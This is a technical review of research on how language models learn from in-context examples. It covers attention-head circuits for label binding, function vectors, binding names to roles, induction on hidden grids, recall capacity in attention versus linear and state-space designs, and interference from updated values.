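Exact matching can't explain how models use meaningless labels. If the demonstrations label good reviews "foo" and bad ones "bar", and the query is a new review, the prompt contains no earlier copy of it. Gao and Gao studied how three open models that were not instruction-tuned (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) handle such prompts. The prompts had up to twelve demonstrations, each a short text followed by one of two labels.

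They scored each prompt by its margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats. At a margin of 0, the model gives both labels the same probability. At 1 nat, the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one, and at 2 nats it is about 7.4 times as likely.

Gao and Gao used two techniques. In patching, they wrote two prompts that differed in one respect, ran the model on both, and copied one internal signal from one run into the other. If the answer changed, that signal carried some of the difference between the prompts. In ablation, they replaced a head's output with its average over many prompts, which removed the head's information about the current prompt. They compared the results with those from doing the same to random heads, because disturbing any large group of heads might affect the answer.

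Researchers found that the model stores, at each label in the prompt, the label's identity and the class of the text before it. Later attention heads use the class to select which labels to read from.

To find where Qwen represents the label's identity, researchers swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. This made the other label correct and changed Qwen's margin by −7.18 nats. Patching only the value vectors at the label positions, in layers 21 to 29 of 36, reproduced 86% of this change.

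An experiment to locate the class kept the labels but replaced one demonstration's text with text from the other class, so that a complaint might come before "foo". This moved the margin by −2.87 nats, and the label positions in the same layers accounted for −2.35 of that. In the eight heads that read the slots most sharply, patching the keys moved the margin by −0.55 nats and patching the values moved it by +0.10, so the keys hold the class and the values hold the label.

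About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers attend from a label back to the text before it and store that text's class at the label. No writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect. Later, at the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the query. In Qwen, two heads contribute about 40% of this step, but in the other two models the contribution is spread across more heads. Roughly ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with the keys and copy the labels from the slots that match. A group of heads in the last six layers turns much of what the readers collect into a prediction.

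The readers match the class of a demonstration's text rather than its exact wording. When Gao and Gao replaced the text with a different one of the same class and length, the margin moved by only 0.08 nats. "Dull and far too long" and "Flat and lifeless" therefore act as nearly the same key in determining the answer. Matching by class is useful for labelling a new review, but it would be useless for a list in which "cat" and "owl" have different outputs, unless the model gave each word its own key. A single direction in the model's internal space is enough to distinguish the keys for two classes, but a list of twenty words needs far more.

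The model also has to represent the class already, because in these prompts it learns only which label goes with a class. Gao and Gao tried labels that depended on properties such as a word's third letter or whether it had an even number of letters, and the models didn't learn them however many demonstrations the prompt contained. When the researchers wrote the missing key into the slots by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the later parts of the circuit could use the key once it existed.

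### Opening the memory and correcting for order

Demonstrations are rare in ordinary text, so a model that always predicted an earlier label after an arrow would often be wrong. Gao and Gao found a signal that helps control when the readers look at the slots, and it depends mainly on whether any label has appeared more than once. Accuracy was only about 20% with one demonstration per class, but rose to between 60% and 80% with two and to 96% with six. A model could still retrieve a label that appeared only once if other labels in the prompt repeated.

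The signal works through softmax. Attention has to go somewhere, and when these heads have nothing to read they attend to the first position in the prompt, which researchers call an attention sink. In simplified form, a reader's share of attention on the matching slots is:

share = M·e^L / (M·e^L + U + e^S)

M is the number of matching slots, U is the number of other slots, L is the score of each matching slot, and S is the score of the sink. The other slots each score 0, and the rest of the prompt is left out.

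Suppose two slots match and two don't, with L = 2 and S = 4. The reader then puts 21% of its attention on the matches and most of the rest on the sink. In one Qwen reader, adding the repeat signal lowered the sink's score by 3.25 relative to a match. The same drop in this example would reduce S to 0.75 and raise the share on the matches to 78%, without raising their scores.

Gao and Gao's full version of this formula fitted 127 of 140 Qwen heads well on prompts with twelve demonstrations. It failed on prompts with eighteen, where it predicted too much attention on the matching slots for more than 90% of heads. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for the matching slots, and extra demonstrations divide it further.

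The evidence for where the signal comes from is weaker. Sixteen early heads in Qwen detect repeated labels, and ablating them removed about half of the difference between prompts with and without repeats. The source of the other half is unknown. In SmolLM3 and Llama, ablating the equivalent heads weakened the signal but didn't change the answers in the way the account predicts. The full link from repeated labels to behaviour therefore holds only for Qwen.

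Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, and their results give a clue about why the gate exists. When the demonstrations in their artificial prompts were always reliable, the model learned the task without a gate. They then changed the prompts so that the right answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated. The model learned this version in four of five training runs, and a gate formed in all four.

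Another group of heads works against whichever label the model saw last. The readers favour recent slots, so without some correction the order of the demonstrations would bias the answer. Gao and Gao call the correcting heads "brakes". These are the effects of ablating readers and brakes on prompts with twelve demonstrations, in nats:

| Heads removed | Qwen3-4B | Random heads in Qwen | Llama-3.2-3B | Random heads in Llama |
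|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Removing the brakes raises the average margin but leaves the model biased towards the most recent label. No single head matters much. The largest effect of removing one head in Qwen was 0.14 nats, so a search for a single lookup head would have found nothing.

A repeated-pair list raises a problem for this account. When the tester draws 20 outputs from a pool of 1,000, most of them appear only once, and that keeps Qwen's gate closed. Yet GPT-3.5-Turbo could retrieve random identifiers that each appeared once in a list of 300 pairs. An exact copy of an input may be enough to trigger an ordinary induction head, regardless of the gate. Gao and Gao didn't test this because their queries were always new.

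### Swapped labels and model size

Gao and Gao used the same methods to revisit the finding by Wei, Lu and colleagues that larger models are better at following swapped labels. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 with ordinary word labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then with the labels swapped. In both cases, the correct answer was the label the demonstrations supported.

The two margins make it possible to separate the influence of the prompt from that of the words' meanings. With ordinary labels, the two influences point the same way and add up. With swapped labels, they oppose each other. Half the sum of the margins therefore gives the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference gives the influence of meaning. All the figures are in nats:

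| Model size | Ordinary labels | Swapped labels | Demonstrations | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, demonstrations and meaning have almost equal influence, so exchanging the labels leaves it with almost no preference. The largest model assigns the demonstrated label about 2.9 times the probability of the label that meaning suggests. Both influences grow with model size, but the influence of the demonstrations grows faster.

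Models of every size had readers, brakes and a working gate. In this family, the ability to follow swapped labels comes from gradual changes in the strength of parts that the smallest model already has, even though the ability can look as if it appears suddenly in large models. The heads that hold back the influence of meaning also become stronger, from a combined 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest.

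The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B still used the base model's heads. Tuning made both influences about 2.5 times as strong and left their ratio almost unchanged. Stronger use of demonstrations may be why instruction tuning helped PaLM models with meaningless labels, but an almost unchanged ratio doesn't explain why tuning made those models worse at following swapped labels.

Gao and Gao limit the account to choices between two labels, short texts and at most twelve demonstrations. They did the detailed work on three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and compared model sizes only up to 8 billion. They didn't study instructions, long tasks or how models bind many classes to many labels. The last of these is closest to what a long list of arbitrary pairs requires.

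### Function vectors

Two groups, led by Hendel in 2023 and Todd in 2024, found that at the end of a few-shot prompt, a small set of attention heads produces a vector that represents the whole task. If the demonstrations pair countries with their capitals, a researcher can get the capital of a new country by adding this "function vector" to the model's internal state on a prompt with no demonstrations.

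Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In 2025, however, Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads and argued that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. They also reported that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, so the two aren't entirely separate mechanisms.

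How a model finds the output probably depends on the task. If it learned the capitals in training, it only needs to identify the task, and one vector can carry that information. But for a list of 20 random pairs, a vector that worked for any query would have to contain all 20 pairs, or about 199 bits in the earlier example. A function vector might cause the model to answer with a German noun, but the model would still have to retrieve the right one from the list.

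Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, looked at how a function vector forms from separate demonstrations. They blocked attention so that the final position could see only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the vector that resulted. After doing this for each demonstration, they tested whether a weighted sum gave the vector for the full prompt:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

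The sum closely matched the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 out of a maximum of 1. Adding the sum to a prompt without demonstrations produced most of the effect of adding the real vector. The main results come from Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, on prompts with three to ten demonstrations.

Later demonstrations usually get more weight. The weights also depend on how informative each demonstration is. "Berlin → Berlin" could come from a task that capitalises words or from one that copies them, while "berlin → Berlin" fits only the first. Wang and colleagues mixed ambiguous and unambiguous demonstrations in a ratio of two to one and found that function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. This preference was stronger when demonstrations could attend to earlier ones, which suggests that the model evaluates each pair partly by using the pairs before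 it.

Adding up demonstrations makes sense when they are all evidence for the same task. In an arbitrary mapping, "cat → Gabel" is no evidence about the output for "owl", so the model has to select one pair and ignore the others. This is closer to what induction heads and the readers described by Gao and Gao do.

### Names bound to roles

Gao and Gao's readers use classes as keys, so their experiments don't show whether models can also use an individual string's identity. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) provides evidence that they can. Its prompts state two relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and then ask about the people involved. Qin, Cohen and Reddy tested 11 open models with about 0.6 to 70 billion weights on family trees, age comparisons and other relationships. The larger models could work out unstated relationships,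 such as that Alice is Carol's grandmother. They did about as well when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

The training text doesn't describe a random string's family, so the model must get the string's role from the prompt. Qin and colleagues asked whether the model stores a fact about each person, such as "Beth's mother is Alice", or stores the family structure separately and attaches names to it. They took the model's internal state at "Eve" in a prompt that began "Daisy has daughter Eve" and used it to replace the state at the first "Beth" in the Alice prompt. If the state at "Eve" had contained the fact that Daisy was her mother, the model should have named Daisy. Instead, it answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so the swap had changed the name but not the role.

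The two parts combine roughly by addition:

state at a name ≈ vector for the name + vector for its role

Qin and colleagues tested this by recording the model's state for the same name in two roles and subtracting one state from the other. This removes the name and leaves the difference between the roles. When they added that difference to the state for one name in a new prompt and subtracted it from the state for another, the model behaved as if the two people had swapped roles.

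To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model with this organisation has to find Beth's role from her name, then her mother's role, then the name attached to that role. The first lookup needs names in the keys and roles in the values, while the last needs the reverse. The researchers removed information about names from selected keys and values by averaging them over prompts with different names. The models still answered well when names were available only in the keys of the first half of the memory and the values of the second half, but not when this was reversed. A very small share of the keys and values was enough.

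They could also edit a single link. In one experiment, they replaced the values that led from Alice's role back to her name with those for Daisy. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but now named Daisy as Beth's mother. No consistent family tree allows both answers. The model evidently stores separate links for the two directions, much as an English-to-German word list is separate from a German-to-English one.

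This is good evidence that an arbitrary string can serve as a key in models trained on ordinary text. The test is easier than a long list because it has only three names and the roles are familiar from training, but harder because answering may take several lookups in a row. The models mostly stored the stated relationships as separate links and combined them when the question arrived, although some answers about family trees suggested that they had combined some of them earlier.

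### Words on a hidden grid

A list of pairs has no structure beyond the pairs, but in 2025 Park and colleagues designed a test using a sequence with a hidden structure. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid and generated a long sequence by moving at random from each word to a neighbour above, below or beside it. The model saw the sequence but not the grid, and had to predict a word that could come next.

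Llama-3.1-8B got better at this as the sequence grew. After about 1,000 words, it gave roughly 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. Its internal representations also changed. When Park and colleagues averaged the model's state at each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the words formed a recognisable grid. The grid became clear shortly before accuracy rose, and they concluded that reorganising its representations had allowed the model to do the task.

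Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two must be neighbours, so "bird" is a valid answer the next time "apple" appears. A model can therefore succeed by looking up what followed the current word before, without any knowledge of the grid. The grid allows only 48 steps from one word to another, and a walk of 1,400 words takes each of them about 29 times on average, so the model has many earlier examples to look up.

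To test this, Arditi reproduced the experiment and switched off different groups of attention heads by setting their outputs to zero:

| Heads switched off | Approximate probability on valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 0.40 |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 0.30 |

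Spreading the probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.20, because a word on the walk has a little over three neighbours on average. Switching off 32 heads of either kind therefore removed most, but not all, of what the model had learned from the walk. Other heads may do similar work, or the model may have a second method.

Arditi also explains the picture of the grid. Previous-token heads mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour in this walk. Averaged over many visits, each word's representation comes to include part of each neighbour's. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. Doing this once made a clear grid appear in the plot.

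When Arditi switched off the induction heads in Llama, the grid remained but accuracy fell to 0.40, so the grid alone is not enough for the task. Switching off the previous-token heads destroyed both the grid and most of the accuracy, but this doesn't show whether the model uses the grid, because those heads are also part of the lookup. Arditi also acknowledges that mixing alone doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads work from the start of the sequence.

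A model that has learned the grid in a useful sense should be able to use it for something other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), using three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B on grids and on words arranged in a line. All four models formed representations that reflected the arrangement.

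In the first test, the models only had to name a valid next word. They did this reliably when they could continue the walk directly, but struggled when the walk was part of a user's message and the answer came in a separate reply, even though their representations of the words were about as good. Arditi's explanation fits this result well. In a direct continuation, the current token is the last word of the walk, so an induction head can look it up. In a separate reply, several tokens come in between, so matching the current token finds nothing useful.

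In the second test, Lepori and colleagues followed the walk with examples of a rule such as "move two places down", written as pairs of words, and asked the models to apply the rule to another word. A lookup can't do this, because words two places apart never follow each other in the walk. The open models did poorly, scoring about 40% at best on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt gave every word's coordinates, some of these models scored over 75%, so they could often work out the rule once they knew the layout.

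Lepori and colleagues describe the learned representations as largely "inert", meaning that the models encode the arrangement but can't use it. They also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions did better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, the two Gemini models were right almost every time.

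## Many pairs, and pairs that change

A tester can make an arbitrary mapping harder by adding pairs, which tests how many a model can track without confusing them. The tester can also make it harder by giving an input a new output partway through the prompt, which tests whether the model can tell the current output from the old ones.

### Several queries on one list

Early tests of associative recall had one query per list and used small vocabularies, often fewer than 50 tokens. Several designs that replace attention with an operation that needs less computation got perfect scores on these tests. Arora and colleagues found in 2023 that the same designs did worse than attention on ordinary text, mostly where the text repeated a rare pair of tokens. Such repeats made up 6.4% of the tokens but accounted for 82% of the average gap. A transformer with 70 million weights predicted these repeats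 better than Hyena, a 1.4-billion-weight model that moves information between positions with filters fixed in training.

They concluded that the tests were too easy and proposed multi-query associative recall. The model has to answer several queries about one list, at varying distances from the pairs, with a large vocabulary. This is one of their examples:

```
A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?
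```

The right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. In the formal definition, the model checks at each position whether the current token has appeared before and, if so, gives the token that followed it.

Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens, with a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention solved the task at every length using a vector of 64 numbers for each position. A simple model with fixed filters got above 90% accuracy only when its vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens.

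### Keeping every pair or compressing them

Standard attention, also called softmax attention, keeps a key and a value for every token in the prompt, so "Owl" and "Treppe" still have their own entries after another thousand pairs. But the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the prompt grows. Linear attention and state-space models instead update a fixed-size state at each token. Their computation per token stays the same however long the prompt gets, but the state has to hold everything the model might need later.

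A model can answer correctly for every list only if its state has at least as many bits as the list contains, such as the 199 bits for 20 pairs and 1,000 possible outputs. With n pairs and V possible outputs, there are Vⁿ possible lists, but a state of b bits can take only 2ᵇ values. If two lists leave the model in the same state, it will give the same answers to both, and at least one answer will be wrong. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ᵇ/Vⁿ on the share of lists with at least one error, so a state that is one bit too small must fail on at least half of all lists.

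The count gives the smallest state that could work, but a real model may need much more. Linear attention stores a pair by multiplying every number in the key by every number in the value and adding the resulting grid to a single matrix. In simplified form, a query then gets back:

output = Σ (query · keyᵢ) × valueᵢ

Suppose the key for "cat" is (1, 0) and the key for "owl" is (0, 1). These keys are perpendicular, so a query for "owl" returns only the vector for "Treppe". If the pair "nettle" and "Honig" is then stored with the key (0.6, 0.8), the same query returns the vector for "Treppe" plus 0.8 times the vector for "Honig". At most d keys of d numbers each can all be perpendicular to one another, so in a list of more than d pairs, some queries also return a multiple of another pair's vector.

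Dennis and colleagues measured the effect in November 2026. They trained one-layer models with similar numbers of weights on lists of random pairs, with these results:

| Pairs in the list | Softmax attention | Direct access attention | Linear attention | State-space model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Chance |
| 128 | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | Chance |
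| 256 | 100% | 100% | 65.2% | Chance |
| 512 | 100% | 100% | 34.0% | Chance |

The linear and state-space models each had a state of 8,448 numbers, so state size can't explain the difference between them. Tripling the state-space model's state raised its score on 64 pairs to 61.3%, but the model still scored at chance on 128 pairs.

Dennis and colleagues designed direct access attention. Each head reduces an input to 12 numbers and uses their signs to choose one of 2¹², or 4,096, memory cells, where it stores the output. A query with the same signs leads to the same cell. With 512 pairs in the prompt, this part of the model needs 1,694 arithmetic operations for each new token, compared with about 2.1 million for softmax attention. However, it needs a large table and trains more slowly.

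The experiment made the task easier for all five designs by giving each position two neighbouring tokens at once, so every input was already joined to its output. A normal language model has to join them itself, in the first layer of the two-layer lookup. The fifth design, which could see only the last eight tokens, still stayed at chance.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026), also published in November, worked out how the capacity of linear attention grows with the size of its state. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, or about 32 pairs from a state of 1,024 numbers. With 32,768 tokens, each pair took about 36 numbers. Increasing the number of weights from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference if the state stayed the same size.

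By this rule, the linear model in Dennis and colleagues' test should have managed about 264 pairs. It retrieved about 174 of the 512 pairs, perhaps because the 64 irrelevant words in each prompt also went into its state. Half of the 8,192 tokens served as outputs, so each answer carried 12 bits, but even 32 numbers per pair take up 512 bits when each is stored at 16 bits. The way these models store pairs therefore limits them long before the number of bits in their state does.

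Lindqvist and Orvieto then used the rule to predict that one layer the size of those in their language models could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. To check this, they trained single layers on lists of 4,096 pairs. Plain linear attention retrieved 3,018 pairs. DeltaNet, a variant that adjusts what is already stored under a key before adding to it, retrieved 3,442.

### Trained for recall or only prompted

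Those layers had been trained only on lists of pairs. To study the effect of ordinary training, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models with about 340 million weights on 15 billion tokens of web text, then tested whether they could copy a passage from the prompt. On passages of 2,048 tokens, a model with softmax attention predicted 95.4% of the tokens correctly, while a DeltaNet model predicted 56% correctly.

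Even DeltaNet's 56% overstates how much it remembered, because the test supplied the correct text up to each point, so a model could often guess the next word without remembering the passage. On passages of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than the roughly 50% it scored without having seen the passage. After further training on copying, it scored 99.8% at that length with no increase in the size of its state.

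The state had therefore been big enough from the start, but training on ordinary text hadn't taught the model to use it. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens in their text completed a rare pair that had appeared earlier, so training on that text does little to reward recall. The copying practice also reduced the model's accuracy at predicting text without a passage to copy, from 49.4% to 22.4%.

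A milder change worked better. During the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated some sentences within documents and gave more weight to predictions that depended on distant text. This raised the linear models' average score on extracting facts from documents by 18.5 points and made them only slightly worse at predicting text in general.

Softmax attention doesn't guarantee recall either. On passages of 4,096 tokens, the softmax model's accuracy dropped to 33%, because the passage and its copy together were longer than any sequence in its training data. The model still had an entry for every token but couldn't use them properly at that distance. Further training on copying fixed this too, at least up to 4,096 tokens.

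### One input with two outputs

In all these lists, an input had only one output. Zhan and colleagues relax this in a task they call joint recall:

```
A a 3 b 2 B b 4 a 1 → B a ?
```

The capital letters are contexts. The input "a" goes with 3 in context A and with 1 in context B. The query here names context B, so the answer is 1. The task is different when an input gets a new output and only the order of the pairs shows which output is current.

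Psychologists have long studied this situation in people. In paired-associate learning, participants study a list of pairs, then see the first item of each pair and try to recall the second. In the AB-AC design, they learn to associate A with B, then the same A with C. With the German nouns, they might learn "owl → Treppe" and then "owl → Lampe" (lamp).

Proactive interference occurs when old pairs disturb the recall of new ones, as when someone asked for the latest partner of "owl" gives an earlier one, "Treppe". Retroactive interference occurs when new pairs disturb the recall of old ones. Both come from pairs the learner has just seen, unlike vocabulary interference, which comes from associations in a model's weights. Chattaraj and Raj (2026) point out in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* that in people, retroactive interference is usually stronger when the test follows soon after learning.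 A lot of practice on the old pairs can reverse this.

A language model has an advantage over those participants because both pairs are still in its context when it answers. But a search for earlier copies of "owl" will find two that match equally well, so the model has to use their positions to choose between them.

### Up to 400 values for each key

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, turned the AB-AC design into a test for language models. The inputs, or keys, were 46 category names, such as "visual art" and "landform". Each key received between 3 and 400 values in turn, with the updates for different keys mixed together. A short stream might include "landform: moraine", "landform: plain", and then "landform: dune". At the end, the model had to give the latest value of every key.

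The models tested had from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion weights. Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The medium-sized and large models all started with perfect scores. At 400 updates, the large ones were still fairly accurate, while all but one of the medium-sized ones had dropped to zero.

With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. As updates accumulated, the wrong answers came from further back, and eventually many were values that had never appeared for that key.

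More updates also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun varied other things separately. Accuracy fell in much the same way when they fixed the number of updates per key and increased the number of keys from 1 to 46. They then kept the stream the same and changed only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked for two keys and less than 5% of the time when asked for 46.

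The stream length and the number of old values per key were the same in both cases, so neither alone can explain that drop. The cases differed in how many answers the model had to find and write out, so the result is not the clear evidence of interference from old values that Wang and Sun take it to be.

The same problem affects their test of longer values, which they made by joining words, as in "AppleOrangeBanana". With 20 updates per key, every model scored below 40% on ten-word values, and most scored close to zero on forty-word values. Wang and Sun think longer values also use up a single limited resource. However, a longer value also gives a model more chances to make a copying error. A model that copied each word correctly 95% of the time would get a whole ten-word value right 60% of the time and a forty-word value 13% of the time, even with no old values to interfere.

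With 100 updates, telling the models to forget all earlier updates to a key raised accuracy by only less than 10 points, and the errors then clustered around where the instruction appeared. It worked much better to insert a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user then started a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it did after 30 to 45 without it.

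### The first value or the latest

Wang and Sun always asked for the latest value, so they measured only proactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj used the same sequences to test both kinds, by asking for either the first value of each category or the latest. They tested 54 models with 3 to 300 values per category, and 39 of the models gave complete data. These are the averages for the 39:

| Values per category | First value correct | Latest value correct |
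|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93.9% | 94% |
| 300 | 24.6% | 3% |

Accuracy on first values was still 96% with 50 values per category and began to fall only beyond that. To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy at all six list lengths into a score with a maximum of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest values, by an average of 69.5 points. Proactive interference was therefore stronger than retroactive interference in every model, the opposite of the usual human pattern. But the gap varied widely. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, so a large gap isn't inevitable in a transformer.

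Model size accounted for 49% of the variation in scores on first values, but only 6% on latest values, which could be chance. Wang and Sun had tested 30 open models and found that larger models did better on latest values. Chattaraj and Raj suggest that their own result differs because they included more models that use only some of their weights for each token. Their size figures are also partly guesses. They list GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano at the same 2.5 trillion weights, although a model sold as "nano" is presumably much smaller. Errors like that could easily hide a real effect of size.

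The finding on reasoning models needs similar care. The six in the sample averaged 178.0 on first values, compared with 150.3 for the other models, but did badly on latest values. OpenAI's o1 had the top score on first values, 186.4, but scored only 22.0 on latest ones. A model would score 22.0 if it got everything right with three values per category and everything wrong with ten or more. It seems more likely that many of o1's answers were missing or cut off than that it could follow three updates perfectly and never ten. Across all the models, 42.5% of the errors on latest values occurred because the model gave no value.

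Another 56.1% of those errors were older values from the right category. Only 0.7% came from a different category, and 0.2% appeared nowhere in the sequence. The last figure conflicts with Wang and Sun's account, in which invented values become common after many updates.

Models may rarely confuse categories partly because of the values used. Both studies used real members of each category, such as "baroque" for visual art, instead of random strings. A model can rule out "baroque" as a landform from the word's meaning alone, without using the pair in the prompt. With "owl → Treppe", nothing about the noun shows which input it belongs to, so models could mix up inputs far more often. These studies are good tests of whether a model can pick the latest of several values, but much weaker tests of whether it can keep arbitrary pairs apart.

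### Lost, misread or passed over

Wang and Sun interpret their results as a limit on working memory. But a model that gives an old value might have lost the current one, misinterpreted which one was requested, or had both available and picked the wrong one. Experiments in *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) help to separate these possibilities.

They first tested prompts that repeatedly assigned new values to one variable, along with comparison prompts of the same length that had no reassignments. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect on the comparison prompts but made 333 errors on the prompts with reassignments, and in 331 of them it gave an old value of the right variable. GPT-4o and two open models with 70 to 72 billion weights answered every comparison prompt correctly but also made errors when there were 64 old values. The old values therefore caused the errors, rather than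 the length of the prompt.

The current value was also still present inside the model. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen dialogues in which a user changes a preference, for example from visual learning to reading. They trained a simple classifier to identify the current preference from the model's last layer at the moment of answering. Even when Qwen answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 84.8%, out of 21 options. With shuffled labels, the figure was at most 6.4%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. These results don't explain the errors, because a classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use.

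*Lost with a Map* (2026) also found that both current and replaced values remain accessible in a dialogue. Preventing eight models from attending to the place where a relevant value first appeared cut their accuracy from 47–61% to 20–24%, so the models rely on those places to answer.

Some of the errors are misunderstandings. In some of Guo and colleagues' dialogues, the user mentioned an old preference again just before the question, which a reader could reasonably take as a change of mind. Qwen gave the current value only 12.3% of the time in these dialogues, and GPT-4o 79.7%. When the user said outright that the old preference no longer applied, GPT-4o's score rose to 98.5% and Qwen's to 62.5%, so many of Qwen's errors remained.

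Even with clear wording, Qwen's answers depended on where the old value appeared. Moving the same sentence about an outdated preference closer to the question raised the share of answers that gave the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. In Wang and Sun's test, which had no such ambiguous reminders, models could correctly explain that the answer was the last value and still give the wrong value.

### How old values can win

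That leaves selection. In the two-layer lookup, the right match got a smaller share of attention as the list grew, and old values can have the same effect. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer model in which the probability of giving a value equals the attention on it. If the current value's score is higher than that of each old value by Δ, and there are k old values, then:

P(current) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + k)

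With Δ = 3, the current value gets about 20 times as much attention as any single old one, yet it still loses once there are enough of them:

| Old values (k) | Probability of the current value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 30 | 40% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 300 | 6% |

Each row has about three times as many old values as the one before, and most steps lower accuracy by 20 to 27 points. This is close to the straight line on a logarithmic scale that Wang and Sun observed. The current value doesn't get weaker in this calculation, so accuracy can fall steadily towards zero without a memory filling up.

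The model also needs a way to give the latest value a higher score. Many transformers represent position by rotating vectors, so the score for a match rises and falls with distance. In Guo and colleagues' simplest example, this cycle repeats every 10 positions. A current value 1 position back is favored over an old value 5 positions back by odds of about 6 to 1. Moving both values 5 positions further back reverses the odds, even though their order hasn't changed. Real models combine many cycles and can learn to take order into account, but the design doesn't guarantee that the most recent value will score highest.

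To test the explanation, Guo and colleagues changed the attention scores directly when the model was about to answer, raising them for the current value and lowering them for the old ones. Accuracy rose from 5.4% to 81.4% in Mistral-7B and from 41.7% to 88.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy barely changed in Qwen2.5-14B, where they used a cruder version of the method. The results show that the models could usually give the current value once their attention was on it, but the method isn't a practical fix because a separate program had to find the right value beforehand.

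In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share of attention was 19.4 points higher when the model was wrong than when it was right. In Llama, the difference was only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance, so misplaced attention may not have caused all the original errors.

The studies also disagree about which old values models most often give instead of the current one. Chattaraj and Raj describe a bias towards the beginning of the sequence, but their evidence is clearest with only three values per category. With longer lists, the average position of the wrong answers was near the middle. Guo and colleagues found a bias towards recent values. When there were eight old values and Qwen answered with one of them, it gave the most recent 43.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% if it had picked at random.

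What a model learned in training can also affect whether it answers with the old value or the new one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two Qwen models on updated facts and found that replacing an unrelated statement in the prompt with an outdated one made both models less accurate. Every answer that changed from right to wrong changed to the outdated value. The outdated values often matched common knowledge, while the updates contradicted it, so both the weights and the prompt supported the old answers. Random pairs remove that advantage, since "Treppe" and "Lampe" are equally arbitrary partners for "owl".

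### Newer models

Some recent reasoning models handle simple updates without difficulty. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 scenarios in which an identifier, such as a room or a locker, changed repeatedly, leaving 256 old values in the prompt. They also included a later mention of an old identifier, clearly marked as outdated.

| Model | Reasoning before the answer | Current value given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One sentence at most | 0 of 36 |
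| GPT-4o | One sentence at most | 4 of 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Extended | 34 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Extended | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extended | 36 of 36 |

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning doesn't help against proactive interference, although they don't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the models also differ in age and training. Still, GPT-5 scored only 99.2 out of about 188 on latest values in Chattaraj and Raj's test. That test required models to follow 46 categories at once, with up to 13,800 pairs in the prompt, while Guo and colleagues asked for a single identifier. A model that can reason at length can search for the last mention of one item, but repeating that search for 46 items in a much longer text takes far more work.

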